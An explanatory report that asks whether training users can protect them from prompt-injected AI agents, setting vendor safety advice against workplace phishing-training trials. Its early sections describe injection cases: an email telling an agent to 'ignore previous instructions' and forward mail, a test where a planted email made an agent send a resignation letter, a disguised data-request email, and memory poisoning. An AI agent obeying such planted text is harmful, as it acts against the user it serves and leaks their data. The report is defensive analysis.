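# Does user training protect against manipulated AI agents?

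## What manipulated agents are and what users are asked to do

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and takes actions with tools, such as sending email or running commands, on a user's behalf. Agents read email, web pages and files as they work, and an outsider can plant instructions in that material to make the agent serve someone other than its user. This is called prompt injection. The companies that sell agents defend against it with model training, filters and limits on what an agent can reach. They also ask users to restrict the agent's access, watch what it does, check its requests and report trouble.

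User training means any teaching meant to make people better at those tasks. Most of the evidence on whether it works comes from workplace courses on phishing, which uses fraudulent emails to trick people into clicking a link or handing over a password.

### How an outsider redirects an agent

An agent works in a loop, unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating until the task is done or the agent needs the user's input. In its example, an agent submits expenses. The agent transcribes each photographed receipt, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and files the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap, the agent might ask whether to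 fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, then read it and try again.

Attackers manipulate an agent at the observing step, because what it reads on one turn shapes what it plans on the next, and a language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from anyone else's. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) attributed this weakness to the way these models take in text. The request, the web page and the email all end up in a single sequence, and the model may follow an instruction from any part of it.

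A user asks an agent with access to their inbox to summarize the unread mail. The agent plans to open the new messages, read them and write a few lines on each. One message, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. When the agent reads it, that instruction enters the model's input along with the user's request. If the model treats it as a command, the agent's next plan includes forwarding the messages, and the agent already has a tool for sending mail. It may then finish the summary, in which case the user still receives what they asked for.

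OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a case involving the company's own browser agent. OpenAI trained an AI model to attack the agent, and the attacker placed an email in a test user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

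Injected text does not have to look like a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Among routine items about role descriptions and budgets, it says that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and should submit a name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for deep research on the day's emails.

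Attackers can also manipulate an agent through its memory or its tools. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker gradually corrupts the notes an agent keeps between tasks. It also describes compromised tools, which can run malicious code and feed instructions to the model. In this report, a manipulated agent is one whose behaviour an outsider has redirected by any of these means. Poisoned memory is especially difficult for a supervising user to deal with, because the agent can keep acting on a false premise long after its source is gone.

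### Why the companies expect some attacks to succeed

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In OpenAI's own tests, an automated attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps, and found strategies that human testers had missed. OpenAI retrained the agent against these attacks, but it expects adversaries to keep adapting.

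Filters that screen incoming text can catch a crude override, but OpenAI reports that they do not usually catch fully developed attacks. To stop something like the restructuring email, a filter has to identify a plausible statement as false, often without the context needed to do so. Anthropic also warns users of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, that the chance of an attack remains "non-zero" despite the company's defences.

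The base rate of attacks (how often they occur among all the messages or actions a user sees) is probably very low. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reported that the company had not yet seen significant use of the technique by attackers. By March 2026, OpenAI was describing real attacks on ChatGPT, though most of those that it knew of had failed because the model refused. A low base rate is good for the user's data, but it also means that someone checking an agent's work will mostly be checking harmless actions.

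### The five tasks

Between them, the two companies ask users to limit the agent's access, give it narrow instructions, watch it work, review its requests before confirming, and report problems. In late November 2026, neither company's main safety page included all five, and some of the advice was about products that no longer existed.

Limiting access comes first for both. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises people to keep financial documents, credentials and personal records away from the agent, set up a dedicated working folder for it, and allow internet access only to sites they trust. It explains that an injection requires an agent that can both read material from outside the user's trusted sources and take actions that could harm the user. Removing either ability makes an attack harder.

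OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* still recommends logged-out mode, which let the agent browse without being signed in to the user's accounts. That mode belonged to Atlas, a browser that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 9 August 2026, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The newer cloud browser, a remote browser that ChatGPT operates for the user, has different controls. According to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks before visiting a new site by default and does not inherit logins from the user's own device. Once the user signs in to a site, however, the session carries over to later tasks until it expires, so anyone who wants the old logged-out protection has to remember to clear it.

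OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stricter setting that limits browsing to stored copies of pages and disables agent mode and other features. OpenAI said in February 2026 that most users do not need this setting, then extended it to personal accounts in June.

Unlike the other safeguards that users control, restricting access works even if nobody notices the attack. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection with little effect on a tightly confined agent could leak data from one with broad access to files and stored passwords. Restrictions also make an agent less useful, since it cannot summarise an inbox it is not allowed to read.

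The second task, giving narrow instructions, appears throughout OpenAI's advice. The company warns against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because broad instructions make it easier for hidden text to steer the model. It repeats the point for newer products. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells people to keep the task specific and treat website content as untrusted. Anthropic's Cowork page has no equivalent advice. The advice is sensible, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has limits. In the resignation example, the user asked only for an out-of-office reply, and the attack still succeeded.

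The guidance on watching the agent has changed the most. In November 2025 OpenAI told users to watch the agent whenever it worked on a sensitive site such as a bank, and compared this to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. A feature called Watch Mode was supposed to enforce this by pausing the agent when the user switched to another tab. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) reports trying Watch Mode on GitHub and an online banking site soon after launch and finding that the agent kept working while he was in a different application.

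OpenAI has since dropped the tip to watch the agent from its main list. The same page still names Watch Mode as a control in ChatGPT agent, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes that product as no longer available. The cloud browser, by contrast, is built to keep working after the user closes the computer, and it stops only when it needs information, a login or a confirmation.

Anthropic still asks Cowork users to watch the agent, but says they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command". It asks them to look for unexpected patterns, such as the agent opening files or websites they never mentioned, or a task growing beyond the original request. Cowork also runs scheduled tasks while the user is away and can't watch. Anthropic recommends keeping sensitive data and consequential actions out of these tasks. It also recommends reviewing the results after each run, though that is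 too late to stop the agent from forwarding an email.

Reviewing requests means reading each permission prompt, in which the agent asks for approval before taking a particular action. OpenAI designs its agents to ask before steps such as sending an email or completing a purchase, and tells users to check both the action and any information it would share. Anthropic recommends the "Manually approve" setting for sensitive accounts, unfamiliar tools and anything hard to undo. In another setting, an automated check screens most actions in the user's place. When Claude clicks and types directly on the user's screen, it asks permission to use each application, but its individual actions bypass the permission checks that apply to other Cowork tools.

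Both the companies and the Forum know that people stop reading these prompts. Anthropic writes that users sometimes tune out approvals when a task needs dozens of them, which is known as approval fatigue. Its remedy in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, is Plan Mode, in which the user reads and approves the whole plan at the start. Plan Mode is better suited to catching ordinary misunderstandings than prompt injection. The hostile text is usually in a document the agent opens partway through the task, after the user has approved the plan, so catching it still depends on someone stepping in during the work.

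Anthropic asks users to stop the task and report it immediately, by email or through a feedback button, if Claude moves to unrelated topics, tries to access unexpected resources or asks for sensitive information unprompted. OpenAI's main list has no reporting step and ends by advising people to stay informed. A report may come too late to protect the person who sends it, but it can help the company protect other users.

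Anthropic holds users responsible for every action Claude takes on their behalf, including purchases, sent messages and anything a scheduled task does while they are away.

### Is it fair to ask?

Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a version of Claude Code for work other than programming. The same day, Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, quoted a line from its safety tips that told users to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". He did not think it fair to ask that of "regular non-programmer users". The safety tips still had the same wording in late November, by which time Anthropic offered Cowork on all its paid plans.

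The more specific signs that Anthropic lists help, but only up to a point. A user who sees the agent forwarding mail when asked for a summary has good reason to stop it. But agents that haven't been manipulated also open files that nobody mentioned. The expenses agent, for example, searches a shared drive for the company's policy, and Anthropic presents this as a model of useful behaviour. To tell this apart from an attack, a user needs some idea of which steps the task requires, and people often hand a task over because they would rather not think about the steps.

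Willison had made a broader version of the complaint in October 2025, when he called security decisions "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, had compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, which people needed to learn about. Willison replied that the average user never did learn to avoid viruses, and that phones have fared better because they tightly restrict what software can do. In the Cowork review, he mentions that he habitually runs Claude Code with its permission checks switched off. He plainly knew the risk, though one developer's habit is weak evidence about users in general.

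The companies generally answer this kind of criticism by saying that the user is one of several layers of defence. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections, monitors traffic for attacks and hires outside testers. These measures don't guarantee protection, so it also asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they grant. OpenAI puts more weight on choice. Some people will accept the remaining risk, and OpenAI thinks they should be able to decide that for themselves.

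OpenAI has also made the user's decision easier in some cases. When its systems detect that ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, they either block it or show the user the information and ask for confirmation. Most people can say whether they want their address sent to a particular site, which is much easier than judging whether anything looks suspicious.

The layers argument is a fair reply to the charge that the companies leave security to their customers, but not to Willison's point about ability. The value of an extra layer depends on what it stops, and neither company's guidance gives a figure for how many attacks users catch. In its June 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum calls human oversight a core safeguard and wants users equipped with the knowledge to manage agents safely. But it also warns that approval steps which people ignore or passively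 click through may create an "illusion of oversight", and it lists the effect of user fatigue among the questions that still need research.

### Why phishing training is the nearest comparison

Employers have been trying to train people against deception for years, and they have measured the results for phishing. A security team can send its staff a harmless imitation of a phishing email, record who clicks, teach some of them, and send another. Agents for general office work are much newer, so anyone asking whether a course can make ordinary, busy people better at catching rare attacks has to start with phishing.

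In November 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to phishing, saying that phishing tries to trick people and injection tries to trick AIs. Taken literally, this comparison puts the agent in the place of the employee who receives the fraudulent email. OpenAI later likened the agent to a customer-service worker whom callers try to mislead, and whose employer therefore caps the refunds the worker can give. The user is closer to the employer in this analogy. A course for agent users would therefore teach the supervisor of the agent being deceived, whereas phishing courses teach the person being deceived.

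Someone targeted by phishing can examine the sender's address, the link and the story in a stranger's message. An agent's user has to judge the work of an agent they chose, which has probably done the job properly many times before. They may never see the malicious email, only a permission prompt or a line in an activity log, and the agent may describe a harmful step as part of the task. The suspicion of strangers that phishing courses try to build is therefore of little help.

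People also fail differently. A phishing attack usually requires the target to act, such as by clicking or typing a password, so an employee who ignores every email is safe from it. With an agent, a user can fail by not paying attention, because an action that needs no approval goes ahead unless someone intervenes. Permission prompts are more like phishing, since the user has to click.

Phishing and agent manipulation are similar enough for the phishing evidence to be useful. In both, attacks are rare among many harmless items, people encounter them while doing something else, and organisations rely on individuals to report them. Phishing results therefore apply most directly to reviewing and reporting, less to watching, and hardly at all to limiting access or giving narrow instructions, which users do before there is anything to detect.

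In phishing research, annual awareness training is a compulsory yearly security course, usually online videos and quizzes. Embedded training is a lesson that appears as soon as an employee clicks a link in a simulated phishing email, on the theory that people learn best just after a mistake. The lure is the story used in the email to get the employee to click, such as a changed holiday policy.

Researchers mostly track two numbers. The failure rate is the share of recipients who click the link in a simulated phishing email, and the reporting rate is the share who report the email to the security team. One rate can change without the other, because an employee who deletes the email counts towards neither.

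A failure rate means little without a control group of untrained participants to compare with the trained ones. If 10 per cent of participants click on a lure email before a course and 6 per cent click on a second one afterwards, the course may have worked, or the second email may have been less tempting. If 6 per cent of an untrained group also clicked on the second email, the course had no measurable effect. If 8 per cent of that group clicked, training prevented two clicks per hundred recipients, which a vendor could truthfully advertise as a 25 per cent reduction.

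Failure rates also leave out false alarms, such as when a nervous employee deletes a genuine invoice. That omission matters more for agents, because a user who stops every unfamiliar action will be safe from injection but will also keep the agent from doing its work.

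## Randomised trials of phishing training at work

In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent its employees ten different simulated phishing emails. About 31 per cent of recipients clicked the link in an email about vacation policy, but fewer than 2 per cent clicked the link in one about a suspended Outlook account. An employer who sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December would have seen the click rate fall sharply without any training.

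Training companies still advertise with before-and-after figures. KnowBe4 (2025), which sells security courses, announced that the average failure rate fell from 33.1 per cent to 4.1 per cent after a year of training. Its courses may have contributed to that fall, but we can't tell how much from these two figures alone, because at UC San Diego Health using a different phishing email could lower the failure rate by as much.

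Comparing people who have had embedded training with colleagues who haven't is no better, because people who have fallen for one email are more likely than others to fall for the next. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed the logs of 17 simulated campaigns that a research university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email, and so saw the lesson, clicked on the next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who hadn't clicked. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of the repeat clicking to lasting differences between people. They estimate that the click and its lesson might have raised the chance of clicking on the next email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, depending on the statistical model.

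Random assignment deals with both problems. When chance decides who gets a lesson and everyone faces the same mix of emails, the difficulty of the emails and the habits of the recipients affect both groups equally. Any difference between the groups that is too big to be luck then comes from the training. Employers and researchers have run at least five such trials on people at work, with results ranging from a small benefit to a small harm.

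### A small gain at UC San Diego Health

The medical centre's own trial is the largest of the five. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses eight months of results for 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. UC San Diego Health had randomly divided them into five groups of just under 4,000. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month, and the order of the emails varied within every group.

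Four of the groups got a lesson whenever they clicked. One lesson was a static web page of general advice from the library of the vendor, Proofpoint. Another was interactive, and employees had to answer questions about a sample email to finish the lesson. The other two were versions of these that the medical centre had rewritten to point out the warning signs in the email the employee had just fallen for. The fifth group, the control, saw only an error page.

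Averaged over the ten lures, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that a trained employee's odds of failing were 9.5 per cent lower than an untrained employee's. The difference is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large, but it is small compared with the differences between lures. The table gives the control group's failure rate for each lure, and the lowest and highest rates among the four trained groups.

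| Lure | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.4–7.5% |
| Medical file on OneDrive | 9.9% | 8.5–9.4% |
| Docusign request | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
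| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

No lesson was consistently the best, and tailoring the advice to the email brought no consistent gain. Training kept at most about four in every hundred employees from being caught, while an attacker who switched from the Docusign email to the one about the dress code would have caught about 17 more trained employees in every hundred.

Many people in the trained groups never saw a lesson, because only employees who clicked were given training, and in a typical campaign only about one in ten did. The 1.7-point figure therefore measures the effect of the whole programme, which is what an employer would want to know before buying it. It may understate the effect of a lesson on someone who reads it.

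Avoiding one phishing email was also a poor sign that an employee would avoid later ones. In the first month 9.7 per cent of employees, trained and untrained combined, clicked, and by the eighth month 56 per cent had clicked at least once. Hundreds of employees avoided seven emails and fell for the eighth. Something similar probably holds for people who supervise agents. A user who refuses one strange permission prompt may still approve the next if it better fits what they expect the agent to be doing.

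The medical centre also requires every employee to take a yearly security course of KnowBe4 videos and quizzes, with a strong focus on phishing. This left no untrained group to compare, so Ho and colleagues compared employees by how recently they had completed the course. The system assigns it again a year after each person last finished, which meant that in any given month some employees had just taken it and others were almost due for the next one, or overdue.

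How recently people had taken the course made no significant difference to whether they clicked. The estimated odds of failing were 0.2 per cent lower for every extra 30 days since the course, the opposite of what would be expected if the training's effect faded with time. In *Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn’t work* (2025), by the local public broadcaster KPBS, study co-author Ariana Mirian said that someone fresh from the course was as likely to click as someone who had taken it eight or twelve months before.

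This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because a course whose benefit didn't fade during the year would produce the same flat line. But that would be surprising, since what people learn about phishing usually fades within months. The finding is directly relevant to employers who plan to cover AI agents by adding a module to the yearly course, since the module would have the same format.

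### Most people closed the lesson

UC San Diego Health recorded how long employees spent on each lesson. Depending on the format, between 37 and 51 per cent of sessions lasted zero seconds, although browsers that block the timing script may account for some of these. More than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees completed 24 per cent of the lessons overall, and 16 per cent of those in the general interactive format.

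People seeing a lesson for the first time finished it 23 per cent of the time, and people who had seen one before finished 24 per cent of the time, so fatigue with these lessons doesn't explain why most went unfinished. Ho and colleagues think the likelier reason is that employees treat security as secondary to whatever they are using the computer for.

Employees also left the training unread in an earlier trial. In *Going Spear Phishing*, Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014) sent employees three rounds of carefully written phishing emails, followed by training pages that framed the message in four different ways. The framing had no significant effect on later clicks, and many participants clicked every link or none, whether or not they had received training. Because employees hadn't read the pages, the trial couldn't show whether better framing would have helped. According to Vanderbilt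 University, where one of the researchers was a dean, participants told the help desk they had closed the training page because they worried it was part of the attack, which is how a phishing course would want them to react to an unexpected web page.

An agent company could copy embedded training by staging a harmless injection and showing a lesson to users who approve the resulting action. It would face the same difficulty, because the lesson would interrupt people who had handed over a task to save time, and nothing in these trials suggests they would stop to read it.

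Among UC San Diego Health employees assigned to interactive lessons, those who had completed at least one had 19 per cent lower odds of failing a later phishing test than those who had seen a lesson without completing it. This comparison wasn't randomised, because employees chose whether to finish. Careful people may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to check a link.

Ho and colleagues offer one piece of evidence against that explanation. If finishers were simply more careful people, those who finished the static lessons should have done better too, but each additional static lesson someone completed went with 18.5 per cent higher odds of failing. The two kinds of finisher aren't equivalent, though, because finishing a static lesson meant scrolling to a button at the bottom of the page, while finishing an interactive one meant answering every question, and fewer people did it. Ho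 and colleagues leave the matter open. Even if the lesson caused the whole 19 per cent reduction in the odds of failing and had the same effect on everyone, an email that fools 30 per cent of employees would still fool about 26 per cent.

### More clicks after training, far fewer after warnings

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) of ETH Zurich had by then published a longer trial, *Phishing in Organizations*, in which training appeared to backfire. They worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Over 15 months the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of the employees landed on a training page if they fell for an email, while the other half never saw the page. It explained what had happened, listed the signs the employee had missed and offered a video and quizzes, none of it compulsory.

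The half with training clicked 3,593 times, or about 6.1 clicks per hundred emails, and the half without clicked 3,087 times, or about 5.2 per hundred. The gap was wider for what the researchers call dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling macros in an attached document, with 2,730 in the half with training and 2,155 in the other. Of the employees who clicked on two or more emails, 801 were in the half with training and 647 were in the half without.

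One possible reason is a false sense of security. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants, and 151 completed it. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43 per cent agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. With so few replies, this explanation is at best a suggestion, and Lain and colleagues present it as one.

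Training was associated with a small harm at the ETH Zurich partner company, about one extra click per hundred emails, and a small benefit in San Diego, fewer than two avoided clicks per hundred. Ho and colleagues suggest that the company's result could be explained by its lesson format, which was mainly a static page. That can't be the whole explanation, because the groups given static lessons in their own San Diego study still did better than the control group on most lures.

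In the same trial, Lain and colleagues tested a warning banner above the email. A third of the participants saw a short notice that the message looked suspicious, a third saw a longer one that listed the reasons, and a third saw no banner. Employees without a banner clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those with the short banner and 1,289 for those with the long one, a reduction of about two thirds in each case. The difference between the two banners was not significant.

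Training did not reduce total clicks nearly as much as the banners did in any of these trials, but the test conditions favoured the banners. They appeared on all the simulated phishing emails and on none of the genuine ones, so employees could learn that a banner meant a fake. A real filter flags some genuine emails and misses some attacks, and people who keep seeing banners on genuine emails have reason to start ignoring the banners.

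For agents, the closest equivalent is a notice attached to a particular action, such as the one ChatGPT can show before it sends a user's information to a third party. The ETH Zurich result is a good reason to put effort into such notices, which reach users when they are deciding what to do. The notices still depend on software that can tell when to show them.

### The reminder mattered more than the lesson

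A training page teaches employees, reminds them that phishing exists, and lets them know that someone has noticed their mistake. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate these effects in a trial with 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. The company sent each of them three simulated phishing emails between August and October 2021, at least two weeks apart.

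Some employees saw a lesson as soon as they entered their login details on the fake website. Others received it by email the next morning, and some got no lesson. Part of each of these groups also received what the researchers call a deterrent, an email copied to the employee's manager warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Members of the control group heard nothing, even if they gave away their details.

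Among people who had fallen for at least one email, 7.9 per cent of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7 per cent of those given only the immediate lesson and 1.5 per cent of those given only the deterrent. The deterrent also reduced clicking on links, but the lesson alone did not do so significantly. Combining the two worked no better than using either one. The delayed lesson worked as well as the immediate one, which counts against the theory behind embedded training, that people learn best just after a mistake.

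Lain and colleagues concluded in this second study that the benefit came from being reminded of the threat, since the lesson and the deterrent had little else in common. Interviews with 25 participants, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the three tests, supported this conclusion. Almost all of the interviewees who had seen the training page said they hadn't gone through it, usually because they were short of time or had already understood that it was a test. The few who did read it said they already knew the rules. One of them could recite the signs of a phishing email but had failed all three tests. Most interviewees valued the periodic prompt to stay alert more than the training content.

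The evidence for this account is limited. Those 7.9 and 0.7 per cent amount to about ten people and one person, and the trial lasted only six weeks. The researchers also never tested a reminder by itself. It always came with either a lesson or a threat, and a note to one's manager may motivate people in ways that a friendly reminder would not. The account could still explain why the first ETH Zurich trial found no benefit, since its emails arrived about two months apart on average, long enough for a reminder to wear off.

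The interview findings probably apply to agents better than any of the click rates do. People who knew the signs of phishing missed them because they were hurrying through their mail, and someone clearing a queue of permission prompts is in much the same position. Reminders may be harder to transfer, because every prompt already reminds the user that the agent could do something unwanted, and users can still develop approval fatigue.

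### The fintech trial and its puzzling poster

All of the trials so far used embedded training, so a proper course might do better. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, tested one at an American financial technology firm. One group of employees watched fifteen short videos and took a quiz. Another did the same and then practised sorting sample emails into genuine and fake, with immediate feedback. A control group had no training until the study ended. Within three months of the course, every participant received one simulated phishing email.

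The training was compulsory, and the researchers counted only the 12,511 people who completed their part of the study. In the trained groups, 10.5 per cent clicked and 9.7 per cent reported the email to the security team. In the control group, 9.8 per cent clicked and 8.9 per cent reported it. Neither difference was statistically significant. If training had no effect, chance would produce gaps at least this large more than 40 per cent of the time.

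Click rates here also depended on the lure. Staff at the firm rated each email's difficulty with the Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that combines the number of giveaways, such as spelling mistakes or odd addresses, with how well the story fits the recipient's normal work. Employees clicked on 7.0 per cent of the easy emails, 8.7 per cent of the medium ones and 15.0 per cent of the hard ones. However, the firm's labels don't always follow the scale. The raters called one email hard even though it had the most giveaways, 18, and its story fitted poorly with people's work. The figures therefore confirm that some lures are much more tempting than others, but they are a less convincing test of the scale.

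The paper's title also claims more than its data support. Regulations required the firm to train nearly everyone, so the control group had only 462 people, compared with more than 12,000 in the trained groups. By a rough calculation from the published rates, the results are consistent with anything from training preventing about two clicks per hundred emails to training causing three or four. The small benefit at UC San Diego Health falls within that range.

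The effect of training may have depended on the difficulty of the email. Compared with the control group, trained employees' click rate was about four percentage points higher on easy emails and five points lower on hard ones. Rozema and Davis treat this pattern as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The pattern would matter if real, because the hard emails are the ones that catch most people. But the comparison used only 462 untrained employees, split across three levels of difficulty, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

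An earlier account of the firm's training was more hopeful. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a poster for a symposium at Purdue University, covered about 4,000 employees of the American fintech firm and listed "Training has an impact!" as its first key finding. Employees who had done the interactive exercise reported phishing 37 per cent more often than the control group and 25 per cent more often than those who had only had the lectures. The researchers called the improvement statistically significant.

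The poster almost certainly describes the same trial at an earlier stage. The authors, the type of firm, the three groups and the difficulty scale all match, and the poster has the same subtitle as the first version of the paper. CERIAS, the Purdue security centre that held the symposium, lists the paper as a publication of Rozema's project on phishing training. The most likely reason the sample sizes differ is that the poster covered the employees whose results were in by then, though a separate pilot at the same firm is possible.

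In the larger sample the advantage mostly disappeared. The reporting rate was 9.9 per cent with the interactive exercise, 9.5 per cent with lectures alone and 8.9 per cent in the control group. The interactive group's relative lead shrank from 37 per cent to 11 per cent over the control group, and from 25 per cent to 4 per cent over the lecture group. The comparison with the lecture group is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the small control group. Each of these two groups had about 6,000 people, enough to easily detect a true advantage of 25 per cent. Early results from part of a sample are often more extreme than the final ones, and the poster's figures shouldn't count as separate evidence that training improves reporting.

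### The case for training

Supporters of training can fairly object that most of these employees never received any, since someone who closes a lesson after seven seconds has had no time to learn from it. On this view, the trials show that embedded training is badly delivered, and it would have a larger effect if employers made people finish their lessons.

The fintech trial is the best test of that idea because its trained group included only people who had finished the course. They clicked about as often as people who had not taken it. The yearly course at UC San Diego Health was also compulsory, and having taken it recently made no difference. In the second ETH Zurich trial, employees who failed twice had to complete a lesson, and they did no better on the remaining email than similar people without one, though that comparison involved only about 60 people. Employers can require staff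 to finish a course but have no obvious way to make them pay attention, since someone can leave a video running while they answer their mail.

It's harder to rule out that the lessons were poor. Hydari and colleagues found that the design of the page made a difference at their university. After pages framed around emotions or mental shortcuts, or pages that urged people to report suspicious mail, employees who had clicked were hardly more likely than others to click on later emails. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email slightly increased repeat clicking. But each page was paired with one particular email, so it's hard to separate the effect of the lesson from that of the lure before it. People who engaged with the page also later clicked more than people who dismissed it, which one wouldn't expect from a good lesson.

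The randomised trials tested general and tailored advice, static pages, interactive questions, video lectures and practice with feedback, and none of these produced a large improvement. Ho and colleagues accept that a quite different approach might, such as individual teaching by a live instructor who can explain a person's own mistakes. Such teaching would have to be very effective to justify the cost of giving it to thousands of employees, and it would still have to help people who know the rules but forget to apply them.

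The case for training is stronger for some lures than for others. At UC San Diego Health, the login email fooled 3.4 per cent of the control group and only about 1.1 per cent of the trained groups, a reduction of two thirds, which in relative terms is as large as the effect of the warning banners. But this was one of the weakest lures, so the reduction amounted to just over two clicks per hundred recipients. Training made no clear difference to the Outlook email, which used a similar story about an account problem, although so few people clicked that the comparison is noisy. On the vacation email, which did the most damage, the trained groups were on average less than half a percentage point better than the control group. Attackers can choose their stories, so they don't have to use the ones that training defeats.

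Even a small reduction might be useful. In a company of 10,000 people, 1.7 points would mean 170 fewer clicks each time a phishing email reached everyone. About 1,200 trained employees would still click, though, and an attacker may need only one of them to get into the company's network. The benefit is greater for people who use an agent on their own, because each user's mistakes mainly expose that user's data. If training for agents worked as well as embedded training did in San Diego, these users would be 10 per cent less likely to approve a harmful action, and their risk would fall by the same proportion.

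Training users of AI agents could work better than phishing training, at least at first. The phishing trials measured the effect of one more lesson on people who had already heard the advice. UC San Diego Health already had a yearly course, and the Swiss company in the second ETH Zurich trial gave employees phishing training when they joined and a refresher every year. Many users of agents have probably never heard of prompt injection, so they have more to learn from a first lesson, including precautions they can take before any attack, such as keeping an agent away from sensitive files. Once they know the basics, however, they will be in the same position as the employees who could list the signs of a phishing email but clicked anyway.

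## Laboratory tests, follow-ups and company records

Phishing training looks far more effective in laboratories and classrooms than in the workplace trials. Kumaraguru and colleagues proposed embedded training in 2007, and Ho and colleagues summarise the role-playing experiments that followed. In these experiments, participants who received the training became better at identifying phishing and still remembered the lessons several days later.

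*Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (Baki and Verma, 2021) found similar results by pooling ten studies that compared people given a new kind of training with people given an older kind or none. Training raised performance by 0.68 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average) when the test used emails and by 1.68 when it used websites. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained participant did better than about 75 per cent of the comparison group at judging emails and about 95 per cent at judging websites. More than half of the 82 studies in the review published too little detail to calculate an effect, so these figures come from a small part of the research.

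Beginners seem to gain the most from training. In a 2010 study by Kumaraguru and colleagues, which Baki and Verma also review, people with low or middling scores before training improved and did just as well a week later. Those who already had high scores did not improve. This is encouraging for training users of AI agents, since most of them would start a course on prompt injection as beginners.

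### Tests that announce themselves

Many of these studies use an email line-up, in which researchers show participants genuine and fake emails and ask which are fake. *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) used one at a German state office for surveying and land records. Participants pretended to be an employee called Martin Müller and judged screenshots of 20 emails, half of them fake. If an email contained a dangerous link, the screenshot showed the mouse pointer resting on it, so the real address was visible. Employees tested before a tutorial recognised 62 per cent of the fakes, compared with 80 per cent for those tested straight afterwards.

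Reinheimer and colleagues call this a "best case", because security was the participants' main task. Employees aren't told that half their inbox is fake, so they first have to think of checking a link. The line-up removes that step. It is useful for finding out what people don't know, since anyone who misses a fake with the address on display will probably also miss it in a hurry. A high score is weaker evidence of how people will do at work, because they can have a skill and not use it.

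An experiment by Wright and Marett (2010), which Hydari and colleagues summarise, was closer to everyday conditions. Wright and Marett gave 299 business students a confidential code for a course website, along with training in internet security. In the last week of the nine-week study, the students received an email from a fictitious database administrator asking for the code, and 32 per cent of them gave it away. All the students had received the training, so the experiment can't show whether it helped, only how many people will give away a secret soon after a lesson when they don't know they are being tested.

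*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024), a meta-analysis, pooled 69 studies of security training in general. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar measures by 1.02 standard deviations, but behaviour by only 0.36. The 95 per cent confidence interval for behaviour runs from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true average effect could be zero.

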